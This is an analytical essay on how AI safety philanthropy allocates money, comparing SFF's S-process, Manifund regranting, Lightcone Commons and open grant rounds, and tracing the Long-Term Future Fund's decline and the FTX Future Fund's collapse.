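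A committee that averages its members' opinions tends to favour projects that nobody minds. Suppose five managers score proposals from −5 to 5, and the fund pays for anything that averages at least 2. A solid proposal with scores of 3, 2, 2, 2 and 2 gets funded. A strange one with scores of 5, 2, 1, 0 and 0 averages 1.6 and is rejected, although one manager thinks it's outstanding. Real committees are less mechanical, and the Long-Term Future Fund paid for work that some of its managers doubted.

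Several specialists are harder to fool than one if they check separately. An applicant could probably mislead them most easily through references, because managers who don't know a subject have to ask someone who does. Habryka has pointed out another weakness, which affects donors more than applicants. People who work at the same foundation share a reputation, which gives them a reason to present a united front to the donor and keep quiet about each other's bad grants.

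### Regranting

Each of Manifund's regrantors decides alone what to fund and usually posts the reason publicly. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants by 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million in total. The average grant is about $15,000, far below the Long-Term Future Fund's average.

Many of the grants are small. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, made more than 30 in the budget cycle that began in April 2025, none above $20,000. Some paid about $500 for a trip to a conference. Other grants in that cycle supported an AI safety musical and a TikTok channel. But eight projects received $1.1 million of the $2.0 million that regrantors gave away in the cycle. The largest recipient was Forethought, which researches how to handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. It got $365,000 from five regrantors, including $200,000 from Neel Nanda, who had asked it to apply.

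Regranting favours projects that one well-connected specialist already knows about. These projects don't need a polished application and don't have to appeal to anyone else. Nanda gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship because it had "fallen through the cracks of the existing funding ecosystem". He added that this meant there was no adverse selection, which is the risk that a project still needs money because other funders looked at it and found something wrong.

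Regrantors gave $135,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, and two of the four donors mentioned its trouble getting money from the usual sources. Both also noted possible conflicts of interest. One worked at an organisation that had been collaborating with Lightcone.

Those notes suggest that the obvious way to game regranting is to be friends with a regrantor. An applicant has to persuade only one person, who may have no colleague responsible for challenging the decision. Publishing the reasons for a grant helps outsiders notice favouritism, though often only after the decision. A small budget limits the damage. It's also hard to tell how many people's opinions shaped a grant. Joel Becker was the only regrantor behind $150,000 for Lyptus Research, a new group in Sydney, but he wrote that colleagues had heavily influenced his view of it.

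### An open public round

In summer 2026 grantmaking.ai ran a grant round that was closer to a public competition. According to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, the organisers offered $5,000 to $50,000 per project, all from one donor, Anton Makiievskyi. Individuals could apply without a legal entity. Most of each application was public, and anyone could join the site to comment on it. Three reviewers assessed the proposals, and the organisers set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give away. Successful applicants had to post short public updates every quarter.

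According to Manifund, the organisers screened out 143 of the 581 applications, and 33 projects shared the $1 million, an average of $30,303 each. About 6% of all applications received funding, or 8% of those that passed the screening.

Such a round is most useful to people without contacts whose ideas are easy to explain in public. It suits sensitive work less well, such as a study of a weakness in biosecurity, even though applicants could keep some details private. It can also be awkward for anyone who needs a minimum amount. One volunteer commented that $5,000 would be no use without enough money to quit a full-time job. Someone replied that the volunteer could apply for whatever that would take, such as $30,000 for six months. Reviewers endorsed dozens of projects that the round didn't fund, which is hard to reconcile with another reply's suggestion that money was more plentiful than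 good applicants.

An applicant could try to game the process by getting friends to post early praise. One commenter warned that reviewers might anchor on the first few comments or on familiar names, and suggested that reviewers give their opinions privately before seeing the discussion. The organisers had considered preventing reviewers from seeing each other's scores but decided against it for this round. Paying the top commenters may encourage more careful comments, or it may only encourage more agreeable ones.

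The open call also widened the pool of applicants more than the pool of judges, since all three reviewers (Kidd, Gavin Leech and Marcus Abramovitch) are Manifund regrantors. Applicants they had already turned down as regrantors had a second chance mainly if the public comments changed the reviewers' minds.

### How the S-process values the next dollar

SFF credits the S-process to Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka. The S stands for "simulation", because evaluators and donors can change their inputs and see which grants would result before anyone commits money.

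Each evaluator draws a curve, called a marginal value function, for each project. It shows how much good the evaluator thinks the next dollar would do, given how much the project has already received. The software then gives each dollar to whichever project has the highest marginal value at that point. Only relative values matter, so an evaluator who doubles every number gets the same result.

Suppose an evaluator values the first dollar given to project Alpha at 1, with the value of each further dollar falling steadily to 0 at $200,000. Project Beta's first dollar is valued at 0.8, falling steadily to 0 at $400,000. Alpha gets the first $40,000, which brings the value of its next dollar down to 0.8, the same as Beta's first. The funder then splits any further money so that the next dollar is worth the same at either project.

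| Money to allocate | Alpha gets | Beta gets | Value of the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $40,000 | $0 | 0.8 |
| $180,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 | 0.6 |
| $320,000 | $120,000 | $200,000 | 0.4 |

A donor can use the same kind of curve to decide how much money to entrust to each evaluator. If Alpha and Beta were evaluators instead of projects, a donor with $180,000 would let Alpha direct $80,000 and Beta $100,000. The donor can also fund a project directly. Evaluators don't know their budgets until the end, so each has to rank more projects than the money will probably cover.

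SFF's curves can't rise, so an evaluator can never value a later dollar more than an earlier one. That is reasonable for most organisations but misrepresents projects that need a minimum sum. If a researcher needs $60,000 to leave a job, the first $30,000 may be worth nothing alone. The evaluator has to assign those dollars a value anyway, then check that the final grant is large enough.

### Splitting the bill

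When several people want to fund the same project, the software divides the cost. For example, one donor might have a budget of $1 million and want the project to have $100,000, while another has a budget of $3 million and wants it to have $150,000. They split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, so the smaller donor pays $25,000 and the larger pays $75,000. The larger donor then adds the remaining $50,000, bringing its contribution to $125,000.

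Without this rule, the two donors might together have given the project $250,000, which is $100,000 more than either thought it should have. With the rule, the smaller donor has $75,000 left for the next project on its list, and the larger donor has $25,000. If they also agree about that project, they split its cost too, and so on until the money runs out.

This largely prevents two donors from each waiting for the other to pay, a problem Habryka calls "donor chicken", because each can see the other's plans and neither has to choose between paying the whole bill and paying nothing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has used a simpler version to coordinate with another fund. In late 2023 Tallinn was the largest funder of both SFF's round and Lightspeed Grants, an experiment by Lightcone that recommended $9.62 million in grants, some as small as $1,000. SFF waited for Lightspeed's decisions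 and took them into account so that applicants to both wouldn't accidentally get too much.

Splitting a project's cost can also tempt donors to hide which projects they like. If the smaller donor in the example leaves the project off its list, the larger one pays the full $150,000, so the project loses nothing and the smaller donor saves $25,000. An evaluator can do the same by leaving out a popular group and spending the budget on personal favourites.

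Zvi Mowshowitz, who has taken part in SFF four times, admits in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that people can game the system somewhat, but thinks they can't do it without being obvious. That is fairly convincing for a dozen people who know one another and can read each other's notes, but less so for a platform with many donors, some of them anonymous, because leaving a project off a list looks the same whether or not the donor is being strategic. On Lightcone Commons, the other funders can at least respond when one changes its plans, and a round doesn't end until everyone approves the result.

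### What the S-process favours

The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed its selection process to favour projects that excite at least one evaluator, even if the others are indifferent. A strange proposal that a committee would have rejected for an average score of 1.6 could therefore do well if donors trusted the one evaluator who loved it.

In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 97% of which came from the three recommenders on the Freedom Track. It also recommended $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a fertility company, and marked the company's name with two asterisks. In SFF's 2023 results, each asterisk meant that a recommender wanted to disown the grant publicly.

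The Survival and Flourishing Fund also uses a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated evaluator that averages everyone's curves. It accounted for about 10% of the money in 2025, but 74% of the recommendation for FAR.AI, a large and well-known group. So the process gives some money to projects that many people like moderately.

*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts AI's share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34.33 million at about $29 million and biosecurity's at about $2.5 million. Personal networks also matter, because an algorithm that combines evaluators' opinions can't broaden the range of people they know. In *Zvi’s Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, Mowshowitz reported that most of the money in his first round, in 2021, went to organisations that openly identified with effective altruism.

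Applicants can also do better by asking for a matching pledge, which SFF pays only if other donors contribute. In 2025 the algorithm boosted groups with these pledges to reflect the outside money a pledge might attract. Matching pledges made up about $9.7 million of that year's recommendations. An applicant who would have raised the outside money anyway could ask for a pledge and still get the boost, unless evaluators noticed and corrected for it. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critical post by a 2026 recommender, suggests that several evaluators probably left the relevant settings at their defaults.

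### Speculation grants

An S-process round takes months, so SFF also lets about 40 people approve faster "speculation grants". These speculators' budgets total around $20 million. A speculator can approve a grant within a week of an application, though SFF promises no deadline.

SFF (2025) illustrates the method with a speculator who approves $50,000 for an institute from a $200,000 budget. If the next round recommends $120,000 for the institute, the donor pays only the remaining $70,000. If the round recommends less than $50,000, the institute keeps the $50,000 and gets nothing more.

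The speculator's budget then goes up depending on how much the round's evaluators valued the grant, leaving out the speculator's own opinions if the speculator is one of them. The software measures the grant against the most valuable dollar in the round. Suppose the $50,000 did as much good as $33,000 spent at that top value. The donor chooses how generously to refill budgets overall, and in SFF's example this works out at three times each grant's measured value. The speculator gets back $99,000 and now has $249,000.

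At that rate, a speculator breaks even when the average dollar of a grant is worth a third of the round's best dollar. If the donor chose a multiplier of 1.2 instead, the average dollar would need to be worth 83% of the best one. A higher multiplier gives speculators more freedom to make grants that the next evaluators will only moderately like.

Still, the easiest way for speculators to keep their budgets is to guess what the next evaluators will approve of, which discourages the unusual grants for which individual discretion is most useful. The formula also seems to penalize a harmful grant no more than a useless one, since the speculator loses only the money in either case. SFF says speculators can fund projects the next round is unlikely to value, but those who do will have less to give later.

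Speculators also largely determine which applications SFF considers in its main round. An application needs a speculation grant to be guaranteed consideration, and SFF says that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. Recommenders can add others themselves but rarely do. The S-process can fund a project that only one evaluator strongly supports, but usually only if a speculator has already funded it.

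### The 2026 round

SFF expected its 2026 main round to distribute $14–28 million. SFF recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants, more than twice the top of that range. Manifund breaks down the total by recommender.

| Recommended by | SFF's estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track, six people | $10–20M | $13.49M |
| Freedom Track, three people | $2–4M | $31.22M |
| Fairness Track, three people | $2–4M | $8.02M |
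| Synthetic Mean Recommender | – | $10.40M |

The extra money didn't come with extra time. SFF told recommenders to expect about 30 hours of work each. There were over 200 applications, up from about 120 the year before, so 30 hours allowed nine minutes for each one. Twelve people working 30 hours would have directed about $175,000 per hour, compared with the $20,000 assumed earlier for a Coefficient grantmaker. Even if they spent three times as long, the figure would be $58,000. (Speculators had already filtered the applications, and their time isn't in this estimate.)

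Mowshowitz wrote that he had consistently spent more than 30 hours evaluating applications, sometimes several times that, and still felt "starved for time". He already knew many of the applicants, but he wrote that nobody could keep track of 200 applications at once and that the process was "clearly breaking down". He blamed procedures that made evaluators look at every application several times to little purpose. He still viewed SFF positively overall, and thought better tools and better applicants had improved the 2026 round.

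*SFF is very suboptimal* was harsher. SFF had asked recommenders to spend one hour looking at the top of each of 150 to 200 applications and rating their interest, or about 20 seconds per application. The forms were so long that its author probably didn't read any in full, and evaluators often relied on AI summaries. Many recommenders had never made grants before and got little training. Nobody was responsible for following an organisation from one year to the next. Its author guessed that SFF's grants still achieved more than half of what a better system could with the same money, and considered SFF clearly better than nothing.

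A representative of SFF disputed some of the details in a reply. Recommenders had to skim all of the roughly 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50, and they could divide up the deeper investigations. A bug affecting three proposals had made the skimming task impossible to finish, and SFF fixed it within a day of hearing about it. The representative also said that a shorter form would attract more careless applications, and that speculators had approved over $8 million in April and May, so some applicants didn't have to wait for the main round.

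These corrections matter, but they don't resolve the complaint about time. A recommender who spent 30 hours forming 50 opinions would still have at most 36 minutes for each, and less after any meetings. Another recommender from the same round endorsed the whole critique. However, the confusion that SFF's organisers acknowledged in September came partly from the eligibility rules and the advisory panel, not from the S-process itself.

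### Lightcone Commons

Habryka designed Lightcone Commons partly to fix these problems. A screening team reads every application first. Evaluators can stick to subjects they know, and they don't have to attend meetings or follow a scoring rubric. Applications have four required sections. Applicants don't need a speculation grant to get in, and matching pledges get no special treatment. The platform also shares applications between funders and has imported recent ones from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai.

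Evaluators should expect 40 to 50 hours of work at the start and another 20 to 30 each round. Habryka suggests that a donor needs only two or three hours if they bring a trusted evaluator, about ten if they want to choose among the platform's evaluators, and about fifty if they pick projects personally. Donors who confirm their grants and then don't pay within two months can't take part again.

Lightcone Commons has its own version of speculation grants. A donor can give someone a budget for immediate grants, and the next round repays it. If that person gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the round allocates to the project goes back into the budget. This is simpler than SFF's formula, since the round repays the exact amount of any grant it supports. Donors can still reward good judgement by increasing someone's budget.

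Donors pay 5% on top of their grants, with discounts for large sums. The platform gets 3% and evaluators get 2% of the money they direct. If the first round distributes the expected $45 million, evaluators could earn up to $900,000 in total, or an average of $60,000 for each of the 15 Lightcone had confirmed by November. Paying evaluators should make it easier to recruit good ones and get enough of their time. But it also rewards them for persuading donors to trust them, and donors may take years to find out whether that trust was justified.

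Habryka also has a lot of influence over a platform meant to be neutral. Donors can bring their own evaluators, but Habryka personally chooses the rest. Habryka is also an evaluator and runs an organisation that depends on donations from some of the same donors. Donors have some protection because they can access the evaluations and recorded debates and see when the evaluators disagree.

The first round's results weren't out by 1 November, so it's too early to say whether the lighter rules lead to better grants. SFF's recommenders at least had to glance at every proposal, but Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore whatever lies outside their interests, so applicants working on unfashionable subjects might find that no evaluator covers them.

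### Are these methods too informal?

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy until it lost its funding, has made the most detailed case that AI safety funders judge grants badly because they judge them informally. He looked up the AI safety grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF, and found none who had been a grantmaker at a traditional foundation. He concluded that they had mostly invented their methods or learned them from one another.

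Green-Lowe's model is public funding for homeless services in the United States, where he used to help run grant competitions. Applicants knew the scoring system in advance. A housing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to 3 for enrolling its clients in health insurance. The organisers published the scores, so everyone could see which applications won and why. Green-Lowe would let grantmakers override the points if they explained why in writing.

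He thinks AI governance especially needs such rules because its funders get little feedback. Someone who pays for malaria prevention can check whether fewer people fall ill and gradually learn which grants work, but a funder of AI policy papers may never find out whether any of them made a catastrophe less likely. Without written criteria, grantmakers can drift towards whatever feels comfortable, and applicants have to guess what they want. Green-Lowe says nobody told him how many bills or meetings with officials $2 million was supposed to produce.

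Without feedback on which projects reduced the risk from AI, a funder can't tell which criteria would have picked them out, so it is hard to write a good scoring system. A housing programme can sensibly be scored on the number of apartments it provides, because providing them is its purpose. Meetings with congressional offices are only a means to an end, and giving a lobbying group points for them would encourage it to hold more meetings whether or not they were useful.

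Adding up points also tends to undervalue long shots, which the ARM Fund and others particularly want to support. Suppose a rubric gives up to 10 points for the chance of success and up to 10 for the size of the benefit. A safe project that scores 10 and 2 beats a risky one that scores 3 and 8, by 12 points to 11. But expected value is chance multiplied by size, which puts the risky project ahead by 24 to 20. A better rubric could multiply too, but someone who knows the subject would still have to use their judgement to score speculative research.

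Mainstream funders haven't solved this problem either. *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding* (Wu and Dworkin 2023) observes that common frameworks for evaluating science proposals leave the funder's values implicit. The S-process is more formal in this respect than much of mainstream science funding, since every evaluator has to state what the next dollar to each project is worth. But evaluators don't have to explain their numbers, and those explanations are a large part of what Green-Lowe is asking for.

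It therefore seems right for funders to rely on specialist judgement when funding a new research idea, but also to explain their decisions. A points system would suit work with countable results, such as training courses, better than it suits agent foundations. Funders could also tell applicants what they expect to see before renewing a grant, even for speculative work. Manifund's regrantors already publish reasons for many of their grants, often in a few sentences. Experience from outside the field is also becoming easier to find. For example, Lightcone Commons' evaluators include Stuart Buck, who used to oversee research grants at Arnold Ventures, a large mainstream foundation.

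## Delays, closures and thin staffing

A funder can judge a proposal well and still fail to fill the gap, because the applicant needs the money by a certain date and will often need more a year later. The Long-Term Future Fund paid Logan Smith, who studies the inner workings of language models, $40,000 every six months for two years, and by the end Smith's team had published some of the best-known results in the area (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024, *May 2023 to March 2024*). If the fund had closed after the first payment, it would have paid for six months of unfinished work.

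A reliable funder decides within the time it promised, still has money and staff when a grantee comes back for the next stage, and publishes what it funds often enough for outsiders to notice a change. Decision time and continuity matter most to grantees, while reporting matters more to donors and other funders, who can't step in for a declining fund unless they know about the decline. An unreliable funder can do harm, because others may not fund work they assume it covers.

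### How the Long-Term Future Fund became slow

The Long-Term Future Fund's workload grew much faster than its staff. The first two rows below come from *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, 2023), which Asya Bergal wrote when she stepped down as chair. The third row comes from Zhang and colleagues and the last from Manifund.

| Period | Applications | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
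| 2020 | 211 | 34 | $1.3M |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | $9.1M |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 141 | $5.4M |
| 2025 | – | 20 | $1.2M |

(Manifund puts the fund's giving at around $5–6 million a year through 2024, which hides the peak. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, report payments of $12.16 million over 16 months, or about $9.1 million a year.)

The managers had other jobs and generally gave the fund three to ten hours a week. EA Funds had one full-time employee, Caleb Parikh. If six managers each worked five hours a week, they had about an hour and 40 minutes for each of the 878 applications, including time spent checking references.

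The median applicant between January 2022 and April 2023 heard back within 29 days. But the mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, which suggests that some people waited far longer, and Bergal admitted that the fund couldn't reliably meet urgent deadlines. Her switch from three fixed rounds a year to rolling applications had made this harder, because each application now had its own deadline and managers could no longer plan around a few busy periods. She still thought the switch had brought in grants that other funders would have missed.

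The fund also no longer worked much like a committee. By 2023 only one manager looked at most applications, with Bergal also checking them, so decisions often waited on her. She wrote that the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

Hiring didn't solve the problem. At least five permanent managers left between 2020 and 2023, generally to focus on other work. Bergal found that bringing in people she considered weaker took up more of her time, because she couldn't trust their summaries and felt she had to read the full applications herself.

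A former manager who replied to Bergal thought the lack of time had also made the fund more insular. Managers relied on personal networks, on other people's impressions of applicants, and sometimes on Open Philanthropy's evaluations. Because it takes time to assess a stranger independently, this weakened two of the main arguments for having the fund, which are that open applications are supposed to reach strangers and that managers form their own opinions of them.

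### A fund that faded before it closed

The fund was also short of money in 2023. That August, EA Funds wanted about $2 million more for the next six months than it expected to receive. The fund accepted 37% of applications in the 16 months to April 2023, but 19% in the next 11 months. Donations and Open Philanthropy's matching funds then eased the shortage, and by spring 2024 the fund had lowered its bar for grants to roughly its early 2023 level.

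The fund last explained its grants in the report by Zhang and colleagues. The fund made fewer grants in 2025 than in 2020. Its managers haven't published a full explanation for the drop, but a lack of money probably wasn't the main cause. When the fund closed in August 2026, it had about $3.7 million left, three times what it gave away in 2025. Some of that money may have arrived late, but a fund with plenty of evaluators would presumably have spent more of it.

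Outsiders would have had trouble seeing the decline as it happened. Bergal had stopped requiring detailed reports because managers were overwhelmed with applications, and she thought making more good grants was worth the loss of transparency. The public database that replaced the reports runs late. In October 2026, Manifund's total for the fund's giving that year rose from $0.3 million to $0.69 million in two weeks, when EA Funds added seven grants from the first quarter. EA Funds' chart shows $1.52 million for the same year. A donor who checked the database in late 2025 couldn't easily have told whether the fund had nearly stopped making grants or was just slow to post them.

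### Why the managers stopped

Parikh, the fund's outgoing lead, wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* that one reason for the closure was that the managers thought their other work was more valuable. Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons. Relying on part-timers with other work in the field probably improved the fund's judgement but also made it fragile, because the same people had more attractive things to do as more money reached the field.

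Another reason was the legal and administrative difficulty of some grants. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses EA Funds, could easily handle most of the fund's grants. But many of the ones Parikh was most excited about went to individuals or companies, or supported work close to policy and advocacy. These took a disproportionate amount of time and created legal or reputational risks for the charity. Over time, Parikh began limiting the grants the fund would consider to those the charity could manage.

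Parikh calls this a reasonable trade for the charity and says that disliking it is a personal preference, "rather than a problem the new fund inherits". That seems too generous, because the Transformative AI Fund has the same parent and still accepts all these kinds of applications. It inherits the problem unless the charity improves its processes, and Parikh understands that the charity is trying to do so.

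The managers closed the fund rather than hand its name to the new team, because they thought donors had trusted particular people and a new team would have started with a reputation it hadn't earned.

About a quarter of the remaining money, or $0.9 million, went to the Transformative AI Fund as a seed grant. The other $2.8 million was for existing applicants and longtermist projects, and the old managers kept the final say. Lightcone Commons lists about $2 million from the fund in its first round, so the remaining $0.8 million is presumably going through the old process.

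Lightcone waived its 5% fee on this money, about $100,000 on $2 million, to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. One commenter approved but pointed out that fees were a smaller issue than personal ties, since in such a small field many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

With applicants' consent, the fund also forwarded its open applications to Lightcone Commons. These applicants didn't have to reapply, but someone who had applied in July joined a round whose recommendations weren't due until late October.

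### What is left for ordinary donors

Longview Philanthropy is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, which it launched in August 2022 so that anyone could support work on advanced AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. The fund attracted more than 2,000 donors and granted more than $3.5 million. Longview will include donations received by 30 September 2026 in a final grant round.

The fund doesn't seem to have been failing. Longview Philanthropy reported that in 2025 the fund raised $1.5 million and made six grants from it. But Longview directed over $75 million that year, so the fund made up only about 2% of its giving. Longview says that running such a fund well takes sustained attention and that its strength is advising major donors. One client giving $1 million a year would give two thirds as much as all the fund's donors did in 2025. Closing the fund was probably right for Longview,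 for much the same reason that large funders avoid small grants.

Longview suggests that these donors consider the donation platform Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund, which is separate from the Transformative AI Fund. But since 2023 the Risks and Resilience Fund had relied on just two other funds, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Emerging Challenges Fund, to spend its money.

Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements, and only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was ready for evaluation in 2026. If it passes, it will probably get a share of the money donated from October onwards. The rest of the money will stay unspent until further evaluations in early 2027. Giving What We Can prefers this delay to choosing sooner with less information, which is sensible if the evaluations happen on schedule. Even so, $500 donated in October to reduce the risk from AI may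 go unspent for six months.

Donors who don't want to wait can give to the Transformative AI Fund, Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund or the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund. Giving What We Can lists all three but hasn't finished evaluating any. Donors can also choose a project or regrantor on Manifund, though that requires more knowledge. The newer options are mostly for richer donors. Lightcone Commons, for example, is seeking donors who might give at least $50,000 in a round.

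The field has lost little money from the two funds' closure. They handled about $2.7 million in 2025, less than 0.5% of the AI safety total in Manifund's table for that year, and some of it went to other causes. The closures matter more to donors who want someone they trust to divide a small gift among AI, biological and nuclear risk. They may also matter to policy groups that would benefit from having many small supporters, but only if these funds would have supported them.

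### The FTX Future Fund

The danger of relying on one new donor became obvious in 2022. The FTX Future Fund launched that February, financed mainly by Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund planned to give at least $100 million, and possibly $1 billion, in its first year.

The Future Fund (2022) spent quickly. By June, it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $130 million. Its staff found 25 of these, worth $73 million; regrantors made 168, worth $31 million; and an open call with over 1,700 applications produced 69, worth $26 million. By 1 September the total had reached $160 million, more than 17 times what the Long-Term Future Fund gave in its best year.

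FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, the fund's team resigned the same day and warned that it probably couldn't honour its commitments. It isn't clear how much of the $160 million had reached grantees. Press coverage at the time put the amount given through the Future Fund at about $90 million, which would leave roughly $70 million unpaid, but the two figures may not cover the same grants.

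Payment in instalments made the damage worse. Another Bankman-Fried foundation had awarded the news organisation ProPublica a multi-year grant, but put the payments due in April 2023 and April 2024 on hold. ProPublica told its staff it would continue the work with other resources. A doctoral student at Cambridge had no such resources and dropped out when the Future Fund's money never came, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*.

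Grantees who had already received their money could be asked to return it. US bankruptcy law lets a failed company try to recover some payments made in the 90 days before it filed. It can also pursue payments made in the two years before filing, though those claims are harder to prove. The Future Fund had existed for nine months, so all of its grants fell within the two years. In February 2023 FTX told recipients of its payments to return them by the end of the month, but it did not mention grantees specifically.

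Some organisations could afford to repay what FTX had given them. Effective Ventures, which then housed EA Funds, paid back about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation. BERI, a nonprofit that supports university research on existential risk, also returned all its FTX money. Lightcone Infrastructure, however, had spent nearly all of its roughly $4 million from FTX by the time FTX collapsed. The bankruptcy estate rejected Lightcone's offer of a large part of its remaining assets, and Lightcone was in debt for much of 2023.

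By spring 2024 the FTX estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. It had also concluded that the smallest grants weren't worth the legal cost of pursuing, but some people with grants under $50,000 had already received letters. The two-year limit on such claims expired only in November 2024 (Molly, 2024, *The FTX Bankruptcy Statute of Limitations Has Expired*). A grantee could therefore have finished a project in 2022 and still worried two years later about having to repay the grant, and some would have been better off without one.

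### Who filled in

Open Philanthropy invited applications from affected grantees working on AI risk, biosecurity and building the longtermist community. They could apply if their FTX money had never arrived, or if they had received it and wanted to set it aside to return it. Open Philanthropy would consider the benefits of continuity but otherwise apply its usual standard, which it expected to rise. It warned that it might turn down a sizeable fraction of applicants, and it didn't expect to offer guarantees against recovery claims.

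Open Philanthropy eventually gave $753,162 to help individual Future Fund grantees with career transitions. That figure excludes its grants to affected organisations, which it lists elsewhere, so its total support was much larger, but the total isn't public.

The collapse also weakened the funders who might have replaced FTX. Open Philanthropy's assets had shrunk, partly because Meta's share price had fallen, and it paused most new longtermist commitments, expecting the pause to last about a month. It kept its existing commitments and still considered urgent requests. Karnofsky (2023) announced the end of the pause on 30 January 2023 in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. The Long-Term Future Fund received more applications, found each decision harder, and lost much of one manager's time to the aftermath. A forum post that December asked why the EA Infrastructure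 Fund seemed to have stopped paying even grants it had approved.

Having several funders protects a grantee less than it seems to when the same shock can hit them all. Suppose a project needs two renewals, and its only funder has an 80% chance of being able to pay each time. The project gets both renewals 64% of the time. If it adds a second funder that is just as dependable and fails independently, the chance of getting both rises to 92%. If the second funder instead fails half the time when the first one does, the chance rises only to 81%.

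The recovery claims also changed how the field was organised. After settling with the FTX estate, Effective Ventures announced that it would spin off the projects it housed, so that they would no longer all share one legal structure.

### Was closing the right decision?

Parikh's best argument for closing the Long-Term Future Fund is that it had become less necessary. When it started in 2017, few others made grants in AI safety. By 2026 other funders had large programmes for technical research, policy, career changes and building the field. Bergal had written in 2023 that others taking over the fund's role would be a good outcome. The fund had also begun to withdraw from some areas as they became less neglected. In 2024, for example, it raised its bar for one popular kind of interpretability research because other funders and employers had become interested.

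A fund that keeps going only because it already exists takes up the time of evaluators who could do more elsewhere. If other funders can support the same work, closing the fund frees those evaluators and does little harm to applicants. By August 2026, other funders largely covered small AI safety grants, mostly because of BlueDot Impact.

But the Long-Term Future Fund's giving had fallen sharply long before that, in 2025, and BlueDot's grants before 2026 came to only $12,012. So for much of 2025 no funder with open applications replaced the fund at a similar scale, although Coefficient's career programme and Manifund took some of the same applicants. In late 2024 the fund had been sceptical that others would replace it. People had talked seriously since January 2022 about closing it in favour of another organisation, and many of the proposed replacements had never appeared.

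The closure in 2026 therefore probably did little damage. The decline in 2025 may have done more, and it came without an announcement that could have prompted another funder to step in. How much more is unclear, because the fund hasn't published how many good applications it received that year or what happened to them.

Two possible successors to the fund are also hard to assess. Several managers plan to continue part-time through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which currently considers only projects it finds itself. Manifund could find no grant announcements on that fund's website. The Transformative AI Fund is too new to have a track record.

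### Large funders are often late too

Richer funders don't necessarily answer applicants faster. Manifund collects these figures on response times, except the Long-Term Future Fund's, and they measure somewhat different things.

| Programme | Time | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot rapid grants | 5 days | Average decision |
| BlueDot career transition grants | 12 days | Average decision |
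| Long-Term Future Fund, 2022–23 | 29 days | Median response |
| Transformative AI Fund | 6–8 weeks | Stated time, with a warning of delays |
| Coefficient's calls for training and events | Up to 3 months | Stated limit |
| SFF's 2026 main round | 161 days | Deadline to published results |
| Schmidt Sciences' trustworthy AI call | Over 5 months | Deadline to 1 November, with no awards announced |

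Coefficient can be much quicker when it wants something to exist, as when it approved $10 million in twelve days. Applicants who come through an open call wait longer.

Some large promises don't turn into grants. The Navigation Fund announced that it would give $20 million a year to AI safety. According to Manifund, the money doesn't seem to have appeared, and the promise has been removed from the fund's website. Anyone who held back in 2025 because they expected that money would have made a mistake, and they couldn't have corrected it by reading the fund's grants.

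Large funders can also leave abruptly, and their exits do more damage. The MacArthur Foundation supplied about a third of nuclear philanthropy, while the Long-Term Future Fund gave about 0.2% of the AI safety money in Manifund's table for 2025. But MacArthur gave grantees several years' notice and a final round of funding, and Coefficient handed over its career programme gradually. Good Ventures gave less warning in 2024, and FTX gave none.

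Small funders are more exposed than large ones to the loss of one person. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Transformative AI Fund each depend on about one full-time person. Large foundations can have the same weakness within a single programme. Schmidt Sciences missed its summer deadlines for announcing awards after Michael Belinsky left, though his departure may not be the reason.

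## What the track records show

A fund can answer applicants quickly, keep its staff and still make no difference. To show that it did make one, someone would have to establish that its grantees did valuable work, that they wouldn't have done it without the grant, and that the donor couldn't have done more good by giving elsewhere. A grant can meet one of these conditions and fail another. A researcher might do excellent work that Coefficient Giving would have paid for anyway, and a project that nobody else would fund might turn out to be useless. A grant can also produce good work that wouldn't otherwise exist, when the same money would have bought something better.

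Most of the published evidence is about whether grantees did good work. Much less of it addresses what they would have done without the money, and hardly any compares one funder's results with another's.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's early grantees

Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) is probably still the most systematic outside review of a small existential-risk funder's results. It covers the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, when new managers had begun making more speculative grants. The grantees had had at least two years to produce something by the time of the review. Sempere searched briefly for each one on Google and two forums that the field uses, then judged whether the grant had achieved its stated purpose, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed.

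| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

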